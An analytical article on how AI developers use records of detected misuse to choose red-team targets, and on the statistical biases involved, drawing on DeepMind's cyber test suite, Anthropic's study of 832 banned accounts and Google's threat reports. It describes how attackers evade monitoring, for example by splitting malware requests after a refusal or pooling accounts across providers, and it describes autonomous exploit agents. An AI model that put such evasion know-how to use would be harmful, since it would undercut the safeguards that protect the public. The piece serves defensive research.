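# Setting red-team priorities from detected AI misuse, and the biases this brings

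## How misuse is recorded and how test priorities are set

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Computer security teams have used it for decades. In artificial intelligence, a red team tries to get a model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to do things its developer wants to prevent, such as writing malicious software, scripting a fraud or explaining how to build a weapon. The developer then retrains the model or adds safeguards around it.

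Developers also learn about weaknesses from people who have already tried to misuse their models. They keep records of flagged conversations, banned accounts and investigated operations, together known as misuse telemetry. A red team can use these records to help decide what to test next, since they come from real attackers. However, the records include only the misuse that somebody noticed, investigated and wrote down, and some kinds of misuse are far easier to notice than others.

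### Who chooses the targets

A red team cannot test everything. A language model accepts any text in any language, and many models can also run code and operate other software, while the team has a fixed number of people and usually a release date. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that testers often do not know how to find failures that occur only in rare or critical situations. The test agenda is the team's decision about which harms, actors and methods to spend its limited time on.

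Cyber red teams set their priorities by first modeling the threats that their client faces, then imitating an adversary who might realistically attack. For AI systems, Sinha and colleagues recommend that the team estimate before testing how valuable each part of the system is and how likely somebody is to exploit it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers mentioned a pre-engagement stage, when a team would make these estimates. Companies may well plan more carefully than the literature suggests, but they publish very little of their planning.

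Misuse records are one of several influences on what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, chooses to test. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health help to identify areas of concern, and Anthropic then tests the model against those concerns with difficult prompts. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it defines threat models, which describe the harm a more capable model could make possible, and runs tests with government bodies and private firms. Governments bring knowledge that a company lacks, and Anthropic credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

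### From an act of misuse to a published case

Suppose a criminal wants a language model's help writing a program that steals saved passwords from web browsers. Five things have to happen before the public reads about this person.

A company's usage logs can only capture misuse of its own service, and plenty of misuse happens elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The group had high confidence that an AI model helped to find and weaponise the flaw, but did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini. If that is right, Gemini's logs contain no trace of the case. The group also gathers evidence by responding to break-ins and doing its own research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in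 their work, so each company sees only part of the operation.

Next, the company has to detect the misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that scan conversations as they happen for particular kinds of violation. It compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. It also uses hierarchical summarization, in which software condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an account whose separate requests all look harmless. In a slower search, investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, check internal data against outside threat reports, and watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this work as a safety net for harms that the standard automated detection misses.

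AI companies detect some misuse through outside leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes how the company closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups based on collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one investigation began with recent public reporting on North Koreans who obtain remote technology jobs by fraud. Anthropic found many of their accounts that way, then found more through private exchanges with partners.

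The detection probability of an act of misuse is the chance that the provider notices it, and it depends heavily on what the person asks for. A direct request for password-stealing software is easy to recognise, but someone who asks for the same program one function at a time looks like an ordinary developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who worked in roughly this way after the model refused direct requests. It places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of translating texts, modifying code and building websites, where the same prompt could come from an honest user. Fraud is especially hard to distinguish from honest use. Anthropic found recruitment scammers who pasted in clumsy English and asked for a version that a native speaker might have written, a request that many honest users also make.

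A flag then needs investigation, because many turn out not to be misuse. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, it flagged some conversations that were about current events, which Anthropic discovered after the summarising software analysed several flagged exchanges together. The classifier also flagged the company's own red teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know it was switched on. A raw count of flags would therefore include people discussing the news and testers as well as attackers. For the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, reviewers examine the users identified through the summaries, and Anthropic takes action only against those whose violations the reviewers confirm.

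The investigators must also learn enough to classify the misuse. For cyberattacks, they usually use ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks by tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting past defences or moving from one machine to others in the same network), and by numbered techniques, the means to those aims. The hypothetical criminal's program would fall under the technique Develop Capabilities (T1587) and its subdivision Malware Development (T1587.001).

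Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, show how a company can apply ATT&CK to misuse of a model. They summarised the activity of each of 832 banned accounts, extracted the methods described in each summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK, which has 14 tactics. They selected the 832 from the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned over the same year, choosing those with enough detail to do the matching. ATT&CK itself has gaps. It has no number for an attack in which a model chains the stages together without a human operator, so an investigator who finds that behaviour has no category to record it under.

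Publication is the last step, and companies are openly selective about what they publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company will share findings "when relevant". The introduction to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has identified, so an ordinary password stealer would probably be left out.

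Three large developers publish such reports regularly. OpenAI's first, in February 2024, covered the five state-linked groups, and Microsoft published its own account of them the same day. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. It also publishes reports on single operations, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Google followed in January 2025 with an analysis that, according to TechTarget, concentrated on government-backed hackers and influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group published an update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that November, and more have appeared in 2026. Anthropic's first report was dated March 2025, and others followed in August and November of that year and in September 2026.

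### What selection does to the numbers

Leaving publication aside for a moment, a simple formula covers what happens to misuse on a provider's own service. For any type of misuse *i*:

recorded cases of type *i* = true cases of type *i* × detection probability × chance that a detected case ends up on record in usable detail

The figures in the following table are invented. They describe one provider over one year.

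| Type of misuse | True cases | Detection probability | Chance of usable detail | Recorded cases | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writing | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 200 | 20% | 65% |
| Scam text | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 100 | 79% | 32% |
| Automated intrusion | 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8 | 1% | 3% |

A red team that divided 100 days of work by recorded share would spend 65 days on malware, 32 on scams and 3 on automated intrusion. If it used the true shares, it would spend 20 days on malware, 79 on scams and 1 on automated intrusion. The company observes only the recorded cases, so it cannot tell how much the two plans differ. It needs a separate estimate of detection probability to work out the true shares.

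The shares in the record are wrong because the provider records some types of misuse at a higher rate than others. It records 20% of malware cases (0.40 × 0.50) and 2.5% of scams (0.05 × 0.50). Malware is therefore recorded at eight times the rate of scams, which turns an actual ratio of four scams per malware case into a recorded ratio of two malware cases per scam. If the provider recorded 2.5% of every type, the record would hold only about 126 cases, but the shares would be correct apart from random variation.

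The formula also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose that the provider raises its detection rate for scams from 0.05 to 0.10 while the actual number of scams stays the same. Recorded scams would double from 100 to 200, and a chart of them would seem to show a surge in scamming. Guru and colleagues, for example, report a sharp rise in the proportion of higher-risk accounts during the year they studied, and say that better detection may have contributed to it.

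### Five ways for a record to mislead

The table has a detection bias. The provider notices some kinds of misuse more often than others, so the mix of recorded cases differs from the mix of all cases that occur.

Publication adds another layer of selection, because companies make only some detected cases public. If the invented provider published reports on four intrusions, four malware cases and two scams, automated intrusion would make up 40% of the published cases, compared with 3% of the provider's records and 1% of the actual misuse. A red team working from published reports could therefore start with a very different view of the same year's misuse than a red team inside the company.

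A survivorship effect arises when cases are missing from the record for reasons related to what is being measured. For example, if the best attackers escape detection because of their skill, the detected accounts will make attackers in general look less skilled than they are.

Displacement means that attackers move to another tool, method or target after a defence is put in place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an unusually visible example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had not returned with those reports, OpenAI's records would have shown only the refusal.

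The remaining problem is a feedback loop in which past finds direct the search, which then produces more finds of the same kind. After a criminal used Claude's coding tool in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began to develop a classifier tailored to that type of activity. This was sensible, but it means later records will probably contain more cases of that type whether or not criminals attempt it more often. Testing can start the same loop. Before it launched the computer-operating tool, Anthropic found in its evaluations that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so it built new detection methods in advance. Any spam those methods catch is recorded partly because testers had anticipated it.

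### Two starting points for a test agenda

In threat-informed testing, a team chooses tests based on what real attackers have done. It might read about the Russian-speaking malware developer and check whether a new model will supply a password stealer in innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI explained the reasoning in 2024, saying that how the most sophisticated malicious actors try to use a model is a signal of practices that may spread. The company has since said that information from its investigations helps improve its threat modelling.

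Consequence-first testing begins with how bad a harm would be and whether the model could enable it, whether or not anyone has been caught trying. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a heightened set of protections, its ASL-3 standard, as a precaution. It had not established that the model required them, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key capability tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that they were necessary. This reasoning did not depend on a recorded case of misuse. Some of the protections guarded the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, against theft. Others addressed misuse and focused on universal jailbreaks (general-purpose methods of getting around a model's safeguards) that were relevant to the company's main threat models.

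Teams can combine the two, and they can also use test results to interpret misuse records. Before it reported on the five state-linked groups, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with outside security experts and concluded that the model gave attackers only limited, incremental help. It found the groups' activity consistent with that conclusion. This agreement is mildly reassuring about those five groups, but it is much weaker evidence about any that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had noticed.

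## Google DeepMind's cyber tests built from 12,000 misuse records

Google DeepMind has used records of AI misuse to design hacking tests for Google's Gemini models. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how the researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and ended with a suite of 50 challenges. This is the clearest published example of misuse records being used to decide what to test.

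The team wanted to estimate how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, which puts it beyond most criminals. If a model does part of the work, more people can attempt it. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by pricing the same basket of goods each year. They use a set of typical cyberattacks instead of goods, and plan to estimate the cost of these attacks again as models improve.

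The team first chooses a set of attacks and works out which parts of each cost the attacker most. It then selects tests for those parts and scores how much a model lowers the cost of each part.

### Choosing the attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into a sequence of seven stages, called an attack chain, using a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code or files (weaponization), delivers them, exploits a flaw to get in, installs software, communicates with the compromised machine (command and control), and steals or destroys something.

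To find typical attack chains, the team combined three sources. The first was a dataset of how known hacking groups had used Gemini. The second was a list of significant cyber incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The third was information on how real intrusions unfolded from Mandiant, the Google unit that helps organisations recover from break-ins.

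The team then applied three criteria:

- **Prevalence:** how often the type of attack appears in real incidents.
- **Severity:** how much financial loss, disruption or other damage it could do.
- **Likely benefit from AI:** whether a model could substantially improve the attack or let an attacker repeat it at scale. The team judged this from misuse records and earlier capability tests, and favoured stages that had long depended on human ingenuity, time or rare skills.

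This produced seven chains, of which phishing and malware are the most familiar. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a service with traffic until it fails, and in a man-in-the-middle attack, they secretly intercept communication between two parties. SQL injection inserts database commands into a website's input fields, and cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a page that other people visit. The last, the zero-day attack, uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

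This list is fairly conventional, and for six of the seven chains the paper gives an example from 2018 or earlier. None of its published examples of AI misuse clearly involves denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks, SQL injection or cross-site scripting, so those four chains probably came more from the general incident data than from the Gemini records. The misuse records seem to have mattered more for deciding which stages of an attack deserved attention.

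### Finding the expensive stages

A bottleneck is a stage that is a serious hurdle for the attacker. The team used Mandiant's data to list the hurdles in each chain. A phisher has to gather information about the victim, create a malicious attachment or link, and deliver it. Someone planning a zero-day attack has to find a flaw, write an exploit that works reliably, and use it before the maker patches the flaw. The appendix lists these hurdles for six of the chains but omits cross-site scripting.

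The team checked its list by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google. The team chose thirteen attacks since 2010 for their exceptional impact, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For two attacks each, the experts estimated the working days and money needed to repeat every stage, assuming a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The team converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

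Weaponization passed this mark in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance passed it in seven and averaged 19%. Exploitation, the stage that gets the most attention in AI testing, passed it in four and averaged about 10%.

The survey gives a reason to test reconnaissance that does not depend on the Gemini records. It covers thirteen attacks chosen for the damage they did or could have done, regardless of how rare such attacks might be. But its estimates are rough because they come from ten colleagues at one company reconstructing other people's work.

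### Fifty challenges, eleven solved

For the third step, the team took 50 existing challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, an outside vendor. Because the challenges were unpublished, Gemini was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service, others to avoid detection, and others to work through a simulated network.

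So the misuse records helped determine which skills to test, but the challenges did not come from recorded cases. None of the challenge types measures whether a model can deceive a person, even though the records include attackers who asked for more persuasive fraudulent business emails, and phishing is the first of the seven chains. A capture-the-flag exercise is a poor way to test deception because its success depends on how the victim reacts.

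The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which Google has long since replaced. For each challenge the model could issue up to 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. The results by skill were:

| Skill | Solve rate | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
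| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues give only percentages for each skill. If each challenge belongs to one skill and the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the counts in the last column are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50.

If the counts are right, one more success would have doubled the reconnaissance score. The gap between operational security and reconnaissance could easily be chance. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of error-free commands. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which kinds of attack the model would have helped most.

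The team judged that this model could not give attackers a breakthrough capability. They used the results to draw a heat map of potential cost reductions across the attack stages, which is the closest the paper comes to carrying out the fourth step. The paper does not estimate how many days or dollars Gemini would have saved an attacker. The inflation analogy is a better description of what the method could eventually measure than of these first results.

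### What the records added

Other AI cyber tests at the time focused on finding and exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that these tests neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

In the recorded requests, attackers asked about their targets' infrastructure and about defence organisations. They also asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently, how to add a certificate to the system that manages a company's user accounts, and how to find administrators' network addresses. Many of these are routine IT questions, so a test designer who starts by asking whether a model can hack would probably overlook them. A model could score badly on every hacking challenge and still answer them well.

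The evidence for the three neglected areas is uneven. Gemini scored relatively well on evasion. Reconnaissance appeared often in the misuse records, and the surveyed experts rated its costs as high, but Gemini solved few of the reconnaissance challenges. This is a reasonable basis for testing reconnaissance again with each new model, but weaker evidence that Gemini already gave attackers much help with it.

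Sinha and colleagues make a general case for threat-informed testing. They urge AI red teams to imitate realistic adversaries, as cyber red teams do. Real attackers take the easiest route, which is often through the ordinary software around an AI model, so a team that studies only the model can miss that route.

Sinha and colleagues endorse the criticism that, in much jailbreak research, testers coax a model into producing forbidden text without checking whether a web search would find the same material. A small improvement in the success rate of such attacks may have no effect on real harm. To avoid this, they recommend frequently updated attacker profiles based on threat intelligence and system telemetry.

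Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) reached a related view in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They observe that real attackers often succeed with simple methods, so red teams should not limit themselves to mathematically sophisticated ones. They also advise testers to start from the harm a system could do where people use it, which is closer to consequence-first testing.

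Sinha and colleagues want teams to test more than what they have already seen. They allow speculative threat models for discovering emerging techniques, especially in research, as long as the models are comprehensive and realistic and the test follows them accurately. They do not suggest what share of testing effort a team should reserve for harms and methods its records do not point to. The right share depends on how much the records miss.

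### The attackers missing from the data

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the Gemini dataset as the activity of "known APT actors" from more than 20 countries. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is an organised hacking group, usually backed by a government, that investigators track over time. The dataset has the same name and source as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which has no chapter of findings on ordinary criminals.

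A criminal who used Gemini in 2024 would therefore be missing from the data, and so would a state group that nobody had identified. Because of how the dataset was designed, such attackers had almost no chance of appearing in it, whatever they asked Gemini to do, and collecting more data the same way would not fix this.

A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a test suite. Suppose known state groups use a model for reconnaissance in 50% of their attempts and for writing exploits in 10%, while untracked criminals use it for reconnaissance in 20% and for exploits in 40%. If the record covers only the state groups, reconnaissance will appear five times as common as exploit writing. If the criminals make as many attempts as the state groups, reconnaissance is really only 1.4 times as common (35% of all attempts versus 25%). Collecting 120,000 records of state groups instead of 12,000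 would not correct the five-to-one ratio.

This bias can enter the DeepMind suite in two places. The team used misuse records to judge which attacks would benefit from AI, its third criterion for selecting chains. It also weighted individual techniques based on their prevalence in the wild. The weights do not affect the headline result of 11 out of 50, which is a simple count, but they would affect a red team that used them to decide which techniques to imitate most often.

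The Mandiant data and the list of major incidents reduce the problem because they cover criminals as well as state groups, and because a victim can discover a break-in whichever AI model the attacker used. But these sources mostly contain evidence of what the attacker did, and often not of what help a model gave, so they are more useful for selecting the seven chains than for correcting the technique weights.

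Rodriguez and colleagues do not discuss detection bias in the main text or the appendix. They do not consider which attackers are missing from the misuse data or how their absence might change the weights. In the appendix, they acknowledge that estimates of economic damage are uncertain, for example because companies may overstate their losses and estimates can miss the effects on suppliers. The team plans to keep updating the chains from real-world misuse, but updates from the same source would leave out the same attackers.

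The records come from 2024, so even if Google had detected every attacker, they would still reflect the limits of that year's models. TechTarget reported that the state groups in the records had failed to find novel techniques or vulnerabilities with Gemini. A method can be rare in the records because attackers do not want it, because Google does not notice it, or because the models of the time could not do it. In the last case, the method may become common as soon as a better model arrives, which is when a developer needs a test for it.

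### The suite against Google's findings in 2026

Google's later reports offer only a rough check on the suite because the same company gathered the evidence, but they also cover criminals and tools other than Gemini.

Later evidence supports the emphasis on reconnaissance and evasion. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who asked models to map the staff hierarchies of large companies, particularly in finance and security. One tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer. The group also linked suspected Russian hackers to malware padded with AI-generated decoy code. One program contained 32 instances of code that checked the computer's daylight saving status, apparently to look harmless.

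The suite anticipated AI-developed zero-day exploits less fully. The criminals' exploit that Google reported in May was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool, and it required a valid password. Google inferred from the script's textbook style, abundant explanatory notes and invented severity score that an AI model had helped develop it. The script exploited a mistaken assumption about trust that a developer had written into the tool, a kind of error that conventional scanners tend to miss.

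DeepMind's suite included a zero-day chain, and Rodriguez and colleagues predicted in the appendix that AI could speed up the discovery of flaws. But they associated zero-day attacks with advanced adversaries, and their model scored only 6.25% on exploitation. A team that relied on those scores and the 2024 misuse records might reasonably have given exploitation low priority, while one that gave more weight to severity would have kept testing it closely. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that by August 2026 Google was counting 22 exploited zero-days in a month, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Those counts cover all exploited zero-days, so they do not show how many involved AI.

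Attackers' use of automation advanced even faster. In February 2026, Google said attackers were only beginning to show interest in AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report described a financially motivated attacker who used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft campaign in less than six hours. In November, Google reported an operation that needed no human at any stage of the intrusion.

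The system behind that operation, which Google calls exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch. It works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit for the flaw and launches it, presumably to catch organisations that have not yet updated. DeepMind's network simulations were the nearest equivalent in the 2025 suite, but their limit of 30 commands leaves little room to test a long autonomous campaign. None of the seven chains specifically covered flaws that the software's maker had already disclosed. The Gemini records showed that attackers were already asking about publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2024, but the choice of chains did not reflect this detail, which later proved important.

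DeepMind built its suite to measure how AI helps people attack other targets, so it did not cover the attacks on AI systems that Google reported in 2026. Google (2026) described frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models, a form of corporate espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals had compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to AI models, to steal passwords and access keys. Attacks through a software supplier were already familiar, since the expert survey included SolarWinds, but AI systems were a new kind of target.

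Google also found state-linked groups using software that pools accounts from several AI providers, along with scripts that automatically register and cancel premium accounts. Pooling can hide the pattern of one attacker's requests. If it becomes common, future datasets like the one DeepMind used will contain more fragments of attacks and fewer complete ones.

The 2026 findings also have a detection bias. The evidence about exploit_agent came from a server that its operator had left exposed (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google also notes that current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A more careful operator with a stealthier tool could have done the same thing earlier without Google knowing, so the suite may have missed more than this comparison shows.

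### How Google's cyber tests have changed

Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, dates from May 2024, before the 50 challenges. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists cybersecurity among four areas where the company thinks future models are most likely to create severe risks, which means it chose cybersecurity based on potential harm.

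Google has since added earlier warning points, called tracked capability levels, to its safety framework, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. When a model reaches one, Google has to assess the risk and take proportionate precautions, even though the model is still below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but stayed below the critical level, a considerable change from the earlier model that solved 11 out of 50 challenges.

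By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered cybersecurity as part of a wider assessment of misuse risk that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covered independent testing and the monitoring of accounts after launch, which produces the next round of misuse records.

A capability threshold makes the decision to add protections depend less on which attackers have been caught. Someone still has to choose the tests that show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and DeepMind's search for bottlenecks helps with that choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that companies find the stages of an attack where AI would help most, then write detailed scenarios that name the type of attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage. Misuse records can supply many of those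 details for attackers a company already tracks. For other attackers, the company has to use incident data, expert judgement and tests of what the model can do.

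## Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, mapped by attack technique

Google DeepMind's records covered hacking groups that Google was already tracking. Anthropic's June 2026 study started from banned accounts, so it could include criminals and beginners whom nobody had identified before. Guru and colleagues drew 13,873 observations from the 832 accounts, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in ATT&CK.

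The study left out banned accounts with too little detail to map, which may have skewed the sample. A few vague questions provide little to map compared with the commands, files and error messages from a long session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In the study, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Attackers may prefer it, but accounts that used it may also have been more likely to be included.

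The accounts average 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these figures are so close, each observation is probably one technique used by one account, however often the account used it. If so, someone who wrote fifty malicious programs counts the same as someone who wrote one.

### How Anthropic scores an account

Each account also has a risk score from 0 to 100, which Guru and colleagues calculate by adding three parts:

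- Threat, up to 35 points. This covers how clear the attacker's intent is, their technical skill, any threat intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the attacker's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points. This covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct programmatic access score highest because they can automate actions.
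- Impact, up to 30 points. This combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of them is zero, the risk is zero, which makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention even when one part is absent or unclear. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplication gives a risk of zero. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, addition gives 45. An attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim would also keep most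 of their points.

The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and it can make missing evidence look like low risk. If investigators never find the victims, they may give an account few points for impact, although they can still give some for potential harm. An account that Anthropic investigated thoroughly could therefore outscore an equally dangerous one that it investigated quickly.

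Very few accounts were rated high or critical risk. Anthropic shared 11 months of the data with Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes an annual study of security breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts fewer than 1% of 793 accounts, or at most seven, in those tiers. Nearly all the accounts that Anthropic reports as "medium risk or higher" are therefore medium risk.

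### Common techniques and dangerous ones

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks:

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

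Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that marked high risk nearly as well. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use certain other techniques from the later stages of an attack, including copying stored passwords out of an operating system and planting a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker control a web server remotely. But the highest- and lowest-risk accounts used common techniques such as targeted phishing at about the same rate.

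Ranking by frequency would put lateral movement near the bottom, because it makes up 0.7% of the observations. A red team that divided 100 days by share of observations would give it less than one day. Weighting each technique by the average score of its users would change little. If the 574 accounts that developed capabilities had an average score, their scores would total about 26,900, compared with about 3,000 for the 54 lateral movement accounts. Malware would still get nearly nine times as much attention. To move lateral movement up the list, the team would have to weight severity much more heavily than the scores do.

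The association with risk may be partly built into the score. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, password theft and web shells as carrying the highest "per-actor risk weight" in their scoring. If an account gets extra points for using these techniques, its higher score is not independent evidence that they are dangerous. Lateral movement is still worth testing because an intruder usually needs it to get from one infected laptop to the systems they want to steal from or shut down.

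The study also found that two signals investigators often use to judge attackers were only weakly correlated with risk. The correlation was 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its risk score (1 would be a perfect correlation), and 0.27 between its number of techniques and the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this to the model now supplying much of the skill. That is plausible, but the selection of accounts could also weaken the correlation with the number of techniques. If accounts with only two or three techniques rarely had enough detail to map, the study would contain few of the narrow, low-risk cases that would have made the relationship clearer.

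### Why only 54 accounts used lateral movement

Attackers may seldom ask for this kind of help. Someone who writes malware to sell has no network to move through, and intruders already have established tools for the job. Sophisticated attackers may also use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The firm concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

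Another possibility is that Claude refuses attackers' requests. To find out, Anthropic would need to count the requests for each technique and how many Claude refused. Ten successful uses could come from ten requests that Claude answered, or from a hundred of which it refused ninety. The study does not give refusal rates by technique. Future records may be even harder to interpret without these rates, because Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive.

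Or attackers may ask for help and get it without Anthropic noticing. Logging in to a second machine and copying files from it is routine work for a system administrator, so the request may not look suspicious. Reviewers could examine a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample might have to be enormous. If one account in 100,000 used Claude for lateral movement, a review of 10,000 accounts would probably find none. A more practical test would be for red teamers to run simulated intrusions from ordinary accounts, without warning the detection team, and count how many it catches. Something similar once happened by accident, when Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged the company's own testers.

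A team would respond differently in each case. If attackers rarely ask for help with lateral movement, the team could give it a modest share of its time and repeat the tests when a stronger model arrives. If Claude refuses, the team should try to get around the refusals, since the low count depends on them. If the monitoring misses these requests, the team would need to test the monitoring as well as the model. Records from incident-response companies would also help, because these companies sometimes recover the attacker's tools and can see whether a model was involved.

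### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, but they also point to attackers asking for more help with activity inside networks.

It is easiest to work with odds, the number of riskier accounts for each low-risk account. These rose from 0.504 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.278 (56.1 ÷ 43.9), or about 2.5 times. The odds in the record depend on the attackers and on how Anthropic finds them:

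recorded odds = true odds × (recording rate for riskier accounts ÷ recording rate for low-risk accounts)

The whole shift could occur with no change among attackers if Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to record a riskier account relative to a low-risk one.

For example, suppose that 3,350 riskier and 6,650 low-risk accounts misuse the service in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic records 4% of each group, or 134 riskier accounts and 266 low-risk ones, so 33.5% of the recorded accounts are riskier. In the second half, it records 10.15% of the riskier accounts and 4% of the low-risk ones, or 340 and 266 accounts, so the riskier share rises to 56.1%.

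A smaller improvement in detection would explain part of the rise. The next table assumes that the mix recorded in the first half was accurate.

| Increase in relative recording rate of riskier accounts | True share of riskier accounts in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 39.0% |
| 2.54 times | 33.5% |
| 3 times | 29.9% |

In August 2025, around the middle of the study, Anthropic said it was developing a classifier to detect the kind of activity it had seen in the Claude Code extortion campaign. A change in investigators' priorities could have a similar effect without a new classifier. In the example, if they recorded the same 134 riskier accounts but only 105 low-risk ones, the share would also be 56.1%. The total number of accounts in each half gives a rough way to tell the two cases apart, since it would fall from 400 to 239 in this version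 of the example but rise to 606 in the other.

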